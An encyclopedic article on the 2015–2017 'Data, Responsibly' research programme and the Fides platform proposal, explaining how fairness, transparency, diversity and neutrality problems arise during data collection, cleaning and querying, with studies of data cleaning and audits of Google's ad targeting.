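# "Data, Responsibly" and the Fides Platform Proposal: Fairness, Neutrality and Transparency as Data-Management Problems, 2015–2017

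## The authors, their texts and the properties they named

Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist then at Drexel University in Philadelphia, and several fellow database researchers used the title "Data, Responsibly" for a series of articles, talks and meetings between 2015 and 2017. Companies and public agencies were using algorithms to help decide who got a loan, a job or a place at university, and journalists and legal scholars had begun to object that such decisions could treat some groups worse than others, often in ways that outsiders could not inspect. Stoyanovich and her co-authors argued that some of these problems arise while people collect, share, filter and combine data, before any algorithm makes a prediction, and that database researchers should therefore help address them. In 2017 six of them proposed Fides, a software platform for doing so.

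### The authors and their field

Three of the six, Stoyanovich, Serge Abiteboul and Gerome Miklau, had written the 2016 tutorial that set out the argument. Abiteboul was at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, and the École normale supérieure in Cachan, and Miklau was at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The three had already worked together on controlling who may read data spread over many machines. The other three were Bill Howe of the University of Washington, Arnaud Sahuguet of Cornell Tech in New York and Gerhard Weikum of the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken.

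Abiteboul's field is data, information and knowledge management, particularly on the Web, according to a biographical note from LIG, a computer science laboratory in Grenoble. The others' interests show in their talks at a 2016 seminar, listed in Dagstuhl Reports' *Volume 6, Issue 7, July 2016* (2016). Howe spoke on scientific data, Sahuguet on metadata for "small data", Weikum on the risks of tracking and rating people through social media, and Miklau and Stoyanovich on algorithms that produce rankings.

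Data management is the branch of computer science concerned with storing, combining, querying and sharing data. Its best-known product is the relational database, which keeps facts in tables and lets a user ask for the rows that meet some condition, such as every patient under 30, without specifying how the machine should find them. The field also covers query languages, algorithms for answering queries quickly and ways to exchange data between systems. Abiteboul, Arenas and colleagues (2017), in *Research Directions for Principles of Data Management (Dagstuhl Perspectives Workshop 16151)*, note that "data wrangling", or getting raw data into usable shape, can account for 50% to 80% of the labour cost of an analysis. With that much work going into preparation, many of the choices that shape a result are probably made at that stage.

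Stoyanovich (2017), in *Towards responsible data management*, divided the data science lifecycle into four stages: sharing and annotation, acquisition and curation, querying and ranking, and analysis and validation. Her example was a project to reduce urban homelessness, in which an algorithm recommends a route through services such as emergency shelter and rapid rehousing. At the sharing stage, local communities decide what data to provide. Some anonymise their records, and others withhold data because they fear breaking regulations or losing participants' trust. During acquisition and curation, analysts sort through, align and merge the data, which is full of inconsistencies and missing values. They then filter the merged data with a query and sort it by priority. A learning algorithm receives the data only after these steps.

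### From a newspaper column to a platform proposal

The series began on 12 October 2015, when Abiteboul and Stoyanovich published the opinion piece "Plaidoyer pour une analyse 'responsable' des données" (a plea for "responsible" data analysis) in the French newspaper *Le Monde*. On 20 November they published an English counterpart, *Data, Responsibly*, on the blog of SIGMOD, the data management group of the Association for Computing Machinery. In the reading list of a French slide deck, Abiteboul (2016) treats the two as one piece in two languages. In the English abstract, they argue in general terms that people now leave decisions to algorithms in matters as different as drone strikes and online dating, and that such power brings responsibility.

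In March 2016 Miklau joined Stoyanovich and Abiteboul to give a tutorial in Bordeaux at EDBT, an international database conference. Stoyanovich, Abiteboul and Miklau (2016) summarised it in a two-page paper, *Data, Responsibly*, and wrote that the tutorial's main goal was to draw the data management community's attention to the subject. Most of the technical work they surveyed came from other fields, chiefly data mining and the study of algorithms. Their 86 slides, also titled *Data, Responsibly* (2016), go into far more detail and do not always use the paper's vocabulary.

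A month later Abiteboul and Stoyanovich took part in a workshop at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. The bodies behind two database theory conferences, PODS and ICDT, had called it to choose research directions for the field. Six of the seven themes in the resulting report are technical, such as managing data at scale or coping with uncertain information. The seventh is ethics. In that section, Abiteboul and colleagues claimed that the field's main inspiration in the twenty-first century comes from managing data about people, with an emphasis on solutions that meet ethical requirements. They also asked database researchers to work out how to measure and enforce fairness closer to the data, within the same operations that select and combine tables.

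The seminar "Data, Responsibly" met at Dagstuhl from 17 to 22 July 2016. Abiteboul, Miklau, Stoyanovich and Weikum organised it, and Howe and Sahuguet attended, so all six people who later wrote the Fides paper were present. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Data, Responsibly* (2016) reports 39 participants, ten of them women. Social scientists, data journalists and people from government think-tanks attended along with the computer scientists.

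Stoyanovich brought the argument back to EDBT on 22 March 2017, in the talk with the homelessness example, and gave a longer version that year at AMW, a workshop on the foundations of data management. In June 2017 the six authors published "Fides: Towards a Platform for Responsible Data Science" at SSDBM, a conference on scientific and statistical databases. It is a vision paper, which proposes a system but does not report a finished one.

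### What the seminar's working groups concluded

Seven working groups met during the July seminar. Their summaries in Dagstuhl Reports are short, and they contain more questions and principles than results.

Miklau and four others discussed structural bias, which they decided was better called "structural discrimination". They asked how much of it comes from the algorithm and how much from the input data. They also asked whether the operator of an algorithm should correct biased data at all, since the correction may introduce the operator's own bias. The group kept returning to this last question and recognised that it was repeating the old debate over affirmative action. One remedy they considered was to combine several measurements of the same thing and correct for known errors. But they noted that many causes of discrimination cannot be identified, and that the method assumes most of the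 bias comes from faulty observation, which they thought unlikely in practice. This limits the upstream programme as a whole, because better measurement and more careful merging can correct errors in the data but cannot remedy an unjust situation that the data record accurately.

Nicholas Diakopoulos and Sorelle Friedler wrote up a set of principles for developers and product managers. They started from the position that a human is always ultimately responsible, so that "the algorithm did it" is no excuse. Seven principles follow:

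- auditability, so that outsiders can probe and review the algorithm's behaviour;
- error and uncertainty, which developers should identify and log in the algorithm and in its data sources;
- explainability, in non-technical terms, of decisions and of the data behind them;
- fairness across demographic groups;
- attention to the ethics of experimenting on people;
- privacy;
- responsibility, meaning a visible route to redress and a named role inside the organisation for fixing problems.

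The demands to log errors in data sources and to explain the data behind a decision both reach upstream of the model.

Stoyanovich, Howe, Sahuguet, Weikum and four others asked what it means for an algorithm to explain a decision, and their answer depends on the kind of algorithm. If a set of rules produced the decision, the explanation can be the rules that applied. If the algorithm is a decision tree, a branching series of tests, the explanation can be the path that led to the outcome. For other methods, it should identify the attributes that contributed most. They also wanted explanations to be understandable, manageable, consistent, sound, complete and minimal. These properties are hard to combine in one explanation, since a more complete explanation tends to be longer.

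Another group worked on change over time and proposed a "stepwise" model for cases where reaching a fairness goal at once would reduce perceived usefulness too much. The system moves towards the goal in stages, and each round of decisions informs the next. The group added that the goal may also shift.

The other three groups produced mostly plans. One recommended learning from fields that have dealt with ethical problems for longer, including medicine, bioethics, statistics and journalism. Another began collecting documented cases and described the collection as work in progress. The third looked for business and research opportunities and agreed that the subject needed a common vocabulary. The organisers had hoped for an agenda that emphasised what database researchers could contribute. The closest any group came to this was one item in the third group's list of grand challenges, "vision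 zero data management", meaning systems that withstand design flaws and user errors.

### The shared premise and three kinds of bias

All these texts share a premise that Stoyanovich and colleagues state in the tutorial paper: it is incorrect to assume that findings are unbiased just because machines gathered the data or an algorithm processed it. Bias may come from the data, as when a questionnaire contains biased questions, or from the algorithm, which can reflect its designers' political, commercial, religious or other preferences.

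Over the following year Stoyanovich became more exact about where bias enters. On the tutorial slides, she and her colleagues name two places, data collection and data analysis, and mention fairness in "multi-step data processing pipelines" only as a gap for future research. By March 2017 she had made those middle steps her main point, telling her audience that responsible data science starts with responsible collection, sharing, integration, querying and ranking. So the distinctive database claim, that ordinary data preparation can itself produce unfairness, belongs more to 2017 than to the tutorial.

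The tutorial paper briefly mentions a classification from a 1996 article by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who divided bias in computer systems into pre-existing, technical and emergent. Stoyanovich, Abiteboul and colleagues later explained the scheme at length in *Responsible Data Management* (2022), with examples from hiring.

Pre-existing bias originates in society and enters the system through the input data. For example, scores on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance test, are distributed differently across racial groups. An employer who thinks the scores reflect preparation courses and family circumstances more than ability will regard them as biased evidence about an applicant, while one who thinks they measure ability will not. Stoyanovich and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot settle this disagreement, so people have to postulate pre-existing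 bias based on their beliefs about the world.

Technical bias arises from the operation of the system itself. For example, women may leave the gender box on a job application blank more often than men do, and software commonly fills such gaps with the most frequent recorded value. If 50 men and 50 women apply, and 5 of the men and 20 of the women leave the box blank, the recorded answers are 45 men and 30 women. The software then fills all 25 blanks with "male", so the data shows 70 men and 30 women, even though no one lied or intended to distort it.

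Emergent bias appears only once people use the system. If hiring managers trust its recommendations, and these favour one demographic profile, a feedback loop forms and the workforce grows less diverse.

Of the three kinds of bias, technical bias is the one database researchers can most plausibly help with, because they design the operations that fill gaps, join tables and sort results. Repairing pre-existing bias first requires a value judgement, and emergent bias comes from effects outside the system's direct control. In 2022, Stoyanovich and colleagues still judged that methods for diagnosing and reducing technical bias had received limited attention.

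### A changing list of properties

The authors agreed from the start that responsible data analysis has several properties, but they kept revising the list.

| Text | Properties named |
|---|---|
| Stoyanovich and colleagues, tutorial paper, March 2016 | fairness, non-discrimination, transparency |
| Stoyanovich and colleagues, tutorial slides, March 2016 | fairness, diversity, transparency, neutrality |
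| Abiteboul and colleagues, report of the April 2016 workshop | fairness, transparency and accountability, diversity |
| Stoyanovich, EDBT talk, March 2017 | fairness, diversity, transparency, neutrality, data protection |

One of these differences is only a matter of wording. In the tutorial paper, "non-discrimination" means serving people with uncommon needs, while equal treatment of men and women or of racial groups comes under fairness. A search engine or news recommender that handles popular requests well may fail everyone else, and although each unusual request is rare, together such requests make up the overwhelming majority. The slides make the same point under diversity, with the same citation of the legal scholar Jonas Lerman on people whom big data overlooks. They also use "non-discrimination", but in its ordinary sense, that people who differ only in a protected attribute, such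 as gender, should receive similar treatment.

Neutrality was included less consistently. The word appears in the tutorial paper's title but not in its text, while the slides have a section on neutrality, which includes the principle that large internet platforms should not favour their own services. In the invitation to the July seminar, which Schloss Dagstuhl still displays, the organisers explained "responsibly" as "in a fair, neutral and transparent manner". In their report on the seminar, *Data, Responsibly (Dagstuhl Seminar 16291)*, Abiteboul, Miklau and colleagues (2016) explained the word in terms of ethical and moral norms and legal and policy considerations, and listed the seminar's concerns as fairness, transparency and diversity. Stoyanovich (2017) kept the tutorial's main title for her AMW talk, *Data, Responsibly*, but replaced "neutrality" with "diversity" in the subtitle.

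The April 2016 workshop report omitted privacy from its list because database theorists were already giving it significant attention. Stoyanovich added data protection as the fifth and last property in both 2017 talks, but did not give it a section in either.

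## Fairness, from outcomes back to the input data

In the tutorial paper, Stoyanovich and colleagues define fairness as lack of bias. On the slides, they compare it to good scientific practice, in which researchers collect a representative sample, analyse it soundly and explain how they did both. Most of the fairness slides, though, deal with the outcomes people receive.

### Statistical parity and how to get round it

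In the main example on the slides, a vendor gives each of ten people a good or a bad outcome, such as a loan or a refusal. Five of the ten have red hair, and only one of those five (20%) gets the good outcome, compared with three of the other five (60%). The vendor therefore fails statistical parity, which requires the people receiving an outcome to have the same demographic make-up as the whole population. Red-haired people make up half of this population but only a quarter of those who get the good outcome. The vendor could achieve parity by giving the good outcome to one more red-haired person and one fewer of the others, so that two out of five get it in each group.

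Suppose the vendor replies that it sorted people by hair length and never looked at hair colour. If hair length tracks hair colour, the outcomes can be just as lopsided. Stoyanovich and colleagues use the term "redundant encoding" for cases where another attribute reveals the protected trait. They then replace hair colour with race and hair length with zip code, using 10025 and 10027, two neighbouring areas of Manhattan. Deleting the race column does little good, because the zip code still carries much of the same information. They conclude that one should judge discrimination by its effect on the protected group, whatever the inputs or the process.

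Their real case is Staples, the office-supplies retailer. Its website estimated where each visitor was and offered discounts to those near a rival's store. These visitors tended to live in richer neighbourhoods, so poorer customers paid more, even though the pricing rule concerned only distance to a competitor. (The slide reuses the 20% and 60% from the ten-person example, so these are not measurements of Staples customers.)

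A vendor can also satisfy parity and still exclude people. In another example, it offers a burger discount to two of five red-haired people and two of five others, but the red-haired people it picks are vegetarians, so only the other two accept. A lender could do something similar by deliberately approving the least qualified members of a group and later citing their poor record as a reason to exclude the group.

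The result of a parity check also depends on which population it covers. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 35% of 4,321 female applicants to graduate school and 44% of 8,442 male applicants. But women had applied more often to departments with low admission rates. A gap in the overall rates can shrink or even reverse within subgroups, a pattern called Simpson's paradox.

### Disparate impact in US law

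The slides define disparate treatment as the illegal practice of treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or gender, and disparate impact as the result of doing so systematically. This definition of disparate impact is narrower than the US legal doctrine, under which a neutral rule can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms one group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended the harm. It also fits the Staples case poorly, because a neutral rule produced the gap and income is not among the protected characteristics that the slides list.

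During 2026 several US federal agencies removed the disparate impact doctrine from their regulations. The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding its version, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department will now treat school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The health department issued a final rule to the same effect under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) discusses the rule's possible effects on racial disparities in health.

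Lending rules have changed too. On 29 October, two non-profit groups sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for eliminating or narrowing three protections in its equal-credit regulation, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). But an agency cannot repeal a statute by changing its own regulations, and Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991.

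### Individual fairness and conflicts between criteria

The burger example shows the weakness of comparing only group totals. Individual fairness is the condition that people who are similar with respect to a task receive similar outcomes. The slides take their formal version from a 2012 paper by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. It needs two ingredients. One is a distance d(x, y), which measures how different persons x and y are for the task at hand. The other is a randomised procedure M, which assigns each person a probability for every possible outcome. The procedure is fair if, for every pair of people,

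distance between M(x) and M(y) ≤ d(x, y).

For a loan that is either approved or denied, the distance between M(x) and M(y) can be the difference between x's and y's chances of approval. If d(x, y) is 0.1 and x has a 70% chance, y's chance must be between 60% and 80%. If d(x, y) is 0, their chances must be equal. In this scheme, the data's owner applies M first and the vendor works only with the results, so the vendor cannot bring the bias back. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find the procedure that serves the vendor best among those that meet the condition.

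But someone has to supply the distance d. Stoyanovich and colleagues comment on this with one word, "magic!" This is a serious difficulty, because much of the disagreement about fairness is about who counts as similar to whom. Employers who disagree about what test scores measure will choose different distances, and each can then satisfy the condition using their own. Stoyanovich and colleagues add in the slides that the condition "also leads to group fairness", but this can hold only if d does not place the groups far apart.

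A 2013 paper by Richard Zemel and colleagues, which the tutorial also covers, removes the need to supply a distance measure. Their method learns a new representation of each person by minimising a weighted sum of three penalties, though someone still has to choose the weights. The penalties are for differences between groups, departures from the original data and inaccurate predictions.

Later in 2016, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues and, separately, Alexandra Chouldechova proved that some group criteria conflict with one another. Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants in group A would repay a loan, and 20 of 100 in group B. A lender approves 50 people in A, of whom 40 repay, and 20 people in B, of whom 16 repay. In both groups, 80% of approved applicants repay (predictive parity), and 80% of the people who would repay get a loan (equal opportunity). But the lender has approved 10 of the 50 people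 in A who would default (20%) and only 4 of the 80 in B (5%). Approval rates also differ, at 50% and 20%, so statistical parity fails. Apart from special cases such as perfect prediction, a lender cannot equalise all of these rates while the groups repay at different rates, so the data's owner must still choose a criterion even after repairing the data.

### Three cases from homelessness services

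Dwork and Zemel change the data before a vendor uses it, but they take the dataset as given. *Fides*, however, claims in its abstract that bias in source data goes unnoticed and that pre-processing may introduce more. In her March 2017 talk, Stoyanovich gave three examples from the homelessness project.

In one example, an analyst finds too few women in some outcome groups. The cause may be the query that selected the input data, rather than the model. If the query selects people who have been unsheltered for more than two months, only 10% of them are women. With a threshold of one month, the share is 40%. This could happen if, for instance, 100 people have been without shelter for over two months, 10 of them women, and another 100 for between one and two months, 70 of them women. The wider query then returns 80 women among 200 people. Neither query filters by sex, but the stricter one leaves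 out most of the women because their spells without shelter are shorter.

In this case, the analyst returns to the querying and ranking stage but still has to decide which threshold is right. If the programme exists for people who have spent long periods on the street, 10% may be the correct share, and the analyst needs a reason other than the number of women to change it. The two percentages are illustrative, and Stoyanovich cited no dataset for them.

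In another case, the system makes more errors about young people and so recommends less effective services to them. Their mental-health information may be missing, in which case the analyst should return to acquisition and curation and look for additional datasets.

Minors present a different problem because they are underrepresented in the input data. Stoyanovich thought fixing the model was unlikely to help, since the local providers had never shared the minors' records. The analyst has to go back to the sharing stage and help providers share those records within the limits of regulation and trust.

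In their 2022 article, Stoyanovich and colleagues describe several ordinary operations with similar effects. Selecting people by an affluent zip code may change the racial mix. Joining a table of patients to a table of clinical records may remove young people, because fewer of them have a matching record. In another example, older job seekers leave "years of experience" blank because they fear age discrimination. The software fills the gaps with the most common value, which is too low for them, and the system matches them with jobs that pay less than they would expect.

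They also point out that a proportional sample may not be enough. If Native Americans make up 0.2% of the training data, a model may treat them as outliers and ignore them, even if that is their true share of the population. They cite experiments in which gathering more data on under-covered groups made a classifier more accurate for minorities.

### Experiments on cleaning and missing data

In *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019), Abiteboul and Stoyanovich made the stronger claim that pre-processing is "often the source of algorithmic bias". Invented examples can show that this is possible, but only experiments can show how often it happens and whether better data preparation helps.

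Some of the distortion comes from the people who do the cleaning. *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning* (2026) reports a survey experiment in which cognitive biases systematically influenced how participants cleaned census-like data. The effects persisted across professional roles and seniority levels, so using more experienced staff is unlikely to solve the problem on its own.

Most of the other experiments concern missing values. In *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025), Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel, an independent group at Stellenbosch University, removed values at a rate of 50% from three complete datasets on credit, income and criminal justice. They then either deleted the incomplete rows or filled the gaps with the most common value, a value predicted by regression, or values from the most similar people. They trained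 four kinds of classifier on the results and tested them on complete data. Deletion, the crudest method, gave the highest fairness on average, while filling in the most common value or copying from similar people gave the lowest. It made little difference whether the gaps were random or fell more often on disadvantaged groups.

In *Still More Shades of Null*, Arif Khan, Herasymuk, Stoyanovich and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about deletion. They compared 15 ways of handling missing values on seven datasets, running 29,736 combinations of data, method and model, mostly with values missing from 30% of the rows. No method consistently preserved fairness. They judged deletion the least effective for accuracy, fairness and stability taken together, though it could make the model fairer on one bank's marketing data.

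Filling in missing values generally left a model about as fair as one trained on complete data. On the bank data, the model trained on complete data already had a gap of about 0.2 between groups in the share of deserving people it selected, and most filling methods did not reduce this gap. One method that combines cleaning with training reduced it to about 0.1, but made fairness slightly worse on two other datasets. These results are consistent with much of the unfairness being present before any values went missing.

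An earlier study, *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making* (2024), tested cleaning on errors that were already in the data. Guha, Arif Khan, Stoyanovich, Sebastian Schelter and colleagues trained and evaluated 26,400 models on five datasets. They first checked whether errors were more common in data about disadvantaged groups. Missing values were in four of six comparisons, but suspected wrong labels were more common among privileged people, and the team found no general pattern.

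They then compared models trained on cleaned and uncleaned data. Each configuration combines a dataset, group, model and cleaning method. The table gives the share of configurations in which cleaning significantly changed fairness between groups defined by a single trait.

| What the software repaired | Fairness measure | Worse | No significant change | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Predictive parity | 22.2% | 47.2% | 30.6% |
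| Missing values | Equal opportunity | 37.0% | 48.1% | 14.8% |
| Outliers | Predictive parity | 23.8% | 61.4% | 14.8% |
| Outliers | Equal opportunity | 48.7% | 47.6% | 3.7% |
| Wrong labels | Predictive parity | 47.6% | 19.0% | 33.3% |
| Wrong labels | Equal opportunity | 4.8% | 14.3% | 81.0% |

Outlier repair had the worst record, and it also reduced accuracy in nearly half of the configurations. Correcting labels helped greatly by one measure but hurt more often than it helped by the other, although these results come from only 21 configurations. Results also depended on which groups were compared. In comparisons between people disadvantaged on two traits, such as Black women, and people privileged on both, filling in missing values improved predictive parity in 51.9% of configurations and worsened it in 5.6%.

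These results also bear on the dispute over deleting incomplete rows. In the missing-value tests, the "uncleaned" models were trained on data without those rows, so the comparison is between filling gaps and deleting rows. Deletion did better more often when fairness was measured by equal opportunity, which agrees with Bhatti and colleagues, but filling did better more often under predictive parity. The studies therefore probably disagree partly because they used different measures, datasets and missingness rates. Deletion is an option only during training, because an applicant who leaves a box blank still needs a decision.

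Guha and colleagues also found some encouraging results across 40 cases, each defined by a dataset, protected trait, type of error and fairness measure. In 37 cases at least one cleaning method did not harm fairness, and in 23 at least one improved it. In only 17 did a method improve both fairness and accuracy. The choice of method therefore matters a great deal, but *Fairness without Imputation* (2021) proves that no way of filling in missing data is fair for every later prediction task. A method that works in testing may also fail in use. On a small diabetes dataset, Arif Khan and colleagues found that fairness changed erratically when the amount or pattern of missing data differed between training and testing.

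The order of the steps can also matter. *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers removed duplicates, filtered out maliciously altered records and applied a correction for unfairness. On one dataset, applying the fairness correction first gave a less fair model than applying it last, because the later steps changed the data the correction depended on. Schelter, Stoyanovich and two co-authors built *FairPrep* (2019) to let researchers test fairness corrections together with the cleaning that precedes them.

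## Transparency, diversity and neutrality

A rejected loan applicant usually cannot find out whether the lender's analysts deleted incomplete records or filled in the gaps, though this choice can change how a model treats people like them. In the tutorial paper, Stoyanovich and colleagues argue that transparency involves far more than privacy. Users want to know and control what companies record about them and how they use it. But people also need to audit datasets and algorithms for properties such as fairness and robustness, which requires knowing who created a dataset and how.

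On the slides, Stoyanovich and colleagues argue that regulators should also be able to understand how analysts selected and processed the raw data. People must be able to see their own records and correct errors, as the US Fair Credit Reporting Act already allows. The slides link transparency to accountability, which here means checking that a service performs as it should and uses data as agreed. Such checks can be impossible even when a company keeps everyone's data secret.

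### Testing Google's advertising from outside

The main example on the slides is online advertising, where ad networks follow people from site to site. Google's Ad Settings page showed users some of the interests and traits Google had inferred about them and let them edit the list. Stoyanovich and colleagues ask whether this gave users a real choice or was only a "placebo button".

In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) built AdFisher, a tool that runs automated browsers as simulated users, varies one thing between two groups and compares the ads each group receives. In May 2014 they created 1,000 simulated users who differed only in the gender on their settings page. All 1,000 visited 100 leading employment websites and then collected ads from the *Times of India* site.

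The researchers trained a classifier on the ads shown to 900 users, without deciding in advance which ads to look for, and had it predict the gender of the other 100. It was 93% accurate. To check whether this was luck, they shuffled the gender labels a million times, and hardly any shuffle matched the predictions as well. The ads that best identified the male group were for a career coaching service that advertised executive jobs paying over $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the men and 318 times to the women.

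The tutorial slides report this result but omit the runs that found no significant difference. Datta and colleagues ran five gender experiments, and only this one reached statistical significance. When they repeated it in July, the coaching ads appeared 48 times, down from 2,170. All 48 went to male users, but that was too few for a statistically significant result. Stoyanovich added the July repeat to her slides for the June 2017 talk on *Fides*. The May result is strong evidence about one advertiser's ads in one month, but weak evidence about how common such differences were.

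Another experiment tested whether the settings page showed users everything that affected their ads. Half of the simulated users visited 100 websites about substance abuse while the others did nothing. Afterwards, the settings pages of both groups were empty, but the visitors received 3,309 ads for one rehabilitation centre, 16% of all the ads they saw, and the other group received none for that centre. Three variations of the experiment gave similar results. Datta and colleagues suspected remarketing, in which a business advertises to people who have already visited its website, because the centre's own site was among the 100. If so, Google may not have inferred an addiction, but its settings page still didn't show users the reason for the ads.

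The page did better on choice. Among users with a simulated interest in online dating, those who deleted the interest saw 34 ads containing related words, while those who kept it saw 109. The tutorial slides overstate the difference by reporting that the first group got no dating ads. Similar tests with weight loss were inconclusive.

Datta and colleagues could not determine who caused the gender difference. The coaching service may have asked Google to target men or people with some trait that correlates with being male. Google's software may also have learned on its own that men were more likely to click. Who is to blame depends on which explanation is right, and an outside experiment cannot distinguish between them. Google and the advertiser had enough information to audit each other, but the researchers had access to neither side's records.

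### Provenance, verification and personal control

The slides propose three ways to support transparency, all drawn from existing research. One is provenance, a record of where data came from and how it was processed. Scientists commonly keep such records, and Stoyanovich and colleagues consider them essential for verifying that others collected and analysed data responsibly. In the AdFisher case, a record of the advertiser's targeting choices and Google's predictions would probably have shown why men got the coaching ads.

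Provenance became more important once the argument extended to data preparation. *Fides* states in its abstract that assumptions made during pre-processing have "invisible but significant effects on decisions". For example, when job applicants left the gender box blank, software recorded them all as male. Someone could read every line of the hiring model's code and find nothing wrong, because the substitution happened before the model received the data.

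Abiteboul and Stoyanovich returned to this point in their 2019 article on regulation, *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality*. They argue that publishing a system's source code is rarely enough without some transparency about its data. When the data is too sensitive to release, they suggest publishing statistical summaries with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that including or leaving out any one person's record has little effect on the published result. Individuals need more specific information, because someone given a score of 42 by a system that ranks people for access to a service cannot tell from the number alone why they got it, how they compare with others or how they could improve.

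The same article gives another reason to keep provenance records. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can ask a company to erase their data. The company then has to find every copy of the data and everything derived from it, perhaps including backups. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich observed that production systems typically lacked a strong provenance mechanism and so could not trace these connections. However, provenance records can themselves expose private information, and they show what analysts did but not whether it was justified.

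Datta and colleagues note that an experiment can demonstrate discrimination but cannot prove its absence. Program verification could in principle provide that proof. A verifier analyses the code and tries to prove that a property holds for every possible input, for example that changing an applicant's gender never changes the decision. This normally requires access to the source code. The tutorial paper also mentions zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that might let a company prove a statement about its program without revealing anything else.

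Someone still has to choose which property to verify, and may choose poorly. A program that provably ignores race can still discriminate through zip codes, and a proof about the program does not cover errors in the data it receives. Stoyanovich and colleagues found much research on verifying security, safety and privacy, but little on verifying responsibility.

The other proposal, personal information management systems, would change who holds the data. A typical web service keeps its users' data on its own machines and processes it with its own software. In the system that Abiteboul, Benjamin André and Daniel Kaplan described in 2015, each person would keep copies of their data from these services on their own machine and process it with their own software. Facebook combines data about all its users, whereas a personal system would combine one user's mail, calendar, contacts, bank records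 and social media. Stoyanovich and colleagues hoped that this would reduce fragmentation, loss of control and dependence on a single vendor. It would help the loan applicant less, since the lender would still make its decision outside the applicant's system.

European law has since adopted parts of these ideas, often in weaker forms. Personal systems depend on data portability, the right to move one's data from one service to another. The GDPR has guaranteed this right since 2018. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich asked whether it should cover data that a service gathers from people's behaviour. The EU's Digital Markets Act now requires the largest platforms to include such data and to provide continuous, real-time access to it, but personal systems remain a niche product.

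Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, which gives much less provenance information than a record of each processing step. Regulators have mostly relied on auditing, which the slides recommend when the code is not open, rather than on verification. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Formal proofs of fairness are still largely confined to research.

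### Varied results and missing people

Stoyanovich and colleagues introduce diversity with the example of a dating site. A user searches for women aged 40 or under with at least some college education, and sorts them by income, highest first. The first results are roughly a thousand 40-year-olds with an MBA who earn $150,000. About ten thousand 36-year-olds with a PhD and an income of $100,000 come next, followed by a 27-year-old with a bachelor's degree who earns $80,000. The site has answered the query correctly, but the user sees only one kind of person and most of the women get no attention. In their slides, they also mention this problem in crowdfunding and web search.

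The usual technical remedy, result diversification, picks a set of results that are relevant but unlike one another. It needs a measure of the distance between any two results and a way to combine these distances, such as the average or the minimum. If two of five profiles are identical and the others are very different, the average distance may still be high, but the minimum is zero. Finding the best set is computationally hard, so practical systems use approximations.

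Stoyanovich had worked on a related method with Sihem Amer-Yahia and Tova Milo in 2011. Their system groups comparable profiles and shows the best from each group, so that a 25-year-old with a new degree does not compete with a 40-year-old executive. According to the slides, users saw and liked a wider range of profiles. However, a list can vary in age and education and still include only people from one ethnic group, so someone has to decide which differences the list should reflect.

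Diversification can select only from the records that a query returns. In their 2019 article, Abiteboul and Stoyanovich imagine a query that returns 900 men and 100 women, and a system that must select equal numbers of men and women from them. If it selects 50 of each, a woman's chance of selection is 50% and a man's is under 6%. The analyst could instead relax the query, as in the homelessness example, so that it returns 1,000 men and 500 women. Selecting 50 of each would then make the gap much smaller, with a 10% chance for women and 5% for men.

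This works only if the additional women are in the database. The slides quote Jonas Lerman on the "nonrandom, systematic omission" of people at the margins of big data, whether because of poverty, geography or lifestyle. Someone who rarely uses a phone or a bank card leaves few records, and a better ranking or a broader query cannot make up for the missing data. Stoyanovich and colleagues therefore connect diversity with coverage, the requirement that data about people represent the whole population. They acknowledge that existing diversification methods do not explicitly address coverage and rarely consider data about people.

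Better coverage can conflict with privacy because it means collecting more information about people who are often poor and may have good reasons to avoid being tracked. The homelessness providers who withheld their records faced this problem. Diversifying rankings doesn't create this conflict, so a company may find it easier than filling the gaps in its data.

### Neutrality and the concentration of data

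The slides define two kinds of neutrality, citing a report by the French digital council, CNNum. Net neutrality means that a network carries data without bias based on source, destination or content. For example, an internet provider may not slow down YouTube to favour another video service. Platform neutrality means that a platform may not favour its own services. Stoyanovich and colleagues illustrate it with the European antitrust case against Google. In 2015 the European Commission formally accused the company of favouring its own comparison-shopping service in search results. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024.

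A broader argument about power underlies these definitions. According to the slides, a handful of companies control most of the world's computing resources and most of its data, including everyone's personal data. Stoyanovich and colleagues call this an oligopoly and warn that such companies can destroy competition, control what information people receive and guide their decisions. They give no figures, but such an advantage can reinforce itself. A search engine with more users, for example, collects more data on which results people choose, which it can use to improve its rankings and attract still more users.

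European regulators acted on a similar concern on 16 July 2026, when they ordered Google to give rival search engines access to search data that, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), only Google can collect at scale. Google has appealed, warning of "irreversible harm", according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026).

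The researchers soon disagreed on whether neutrality belonged on their list. The Fides abstract omits it, although Stoyanovich still listed it in her June 2017 talk. Her 2018 slides, *Towards responsible data science*, listed only fairness, diversity, transparency and data protection. Abiteboul (2018) kept neutrality in a keynote that April, with Google search as his example, and a year later it was in the title of his article with Stoyanovich.

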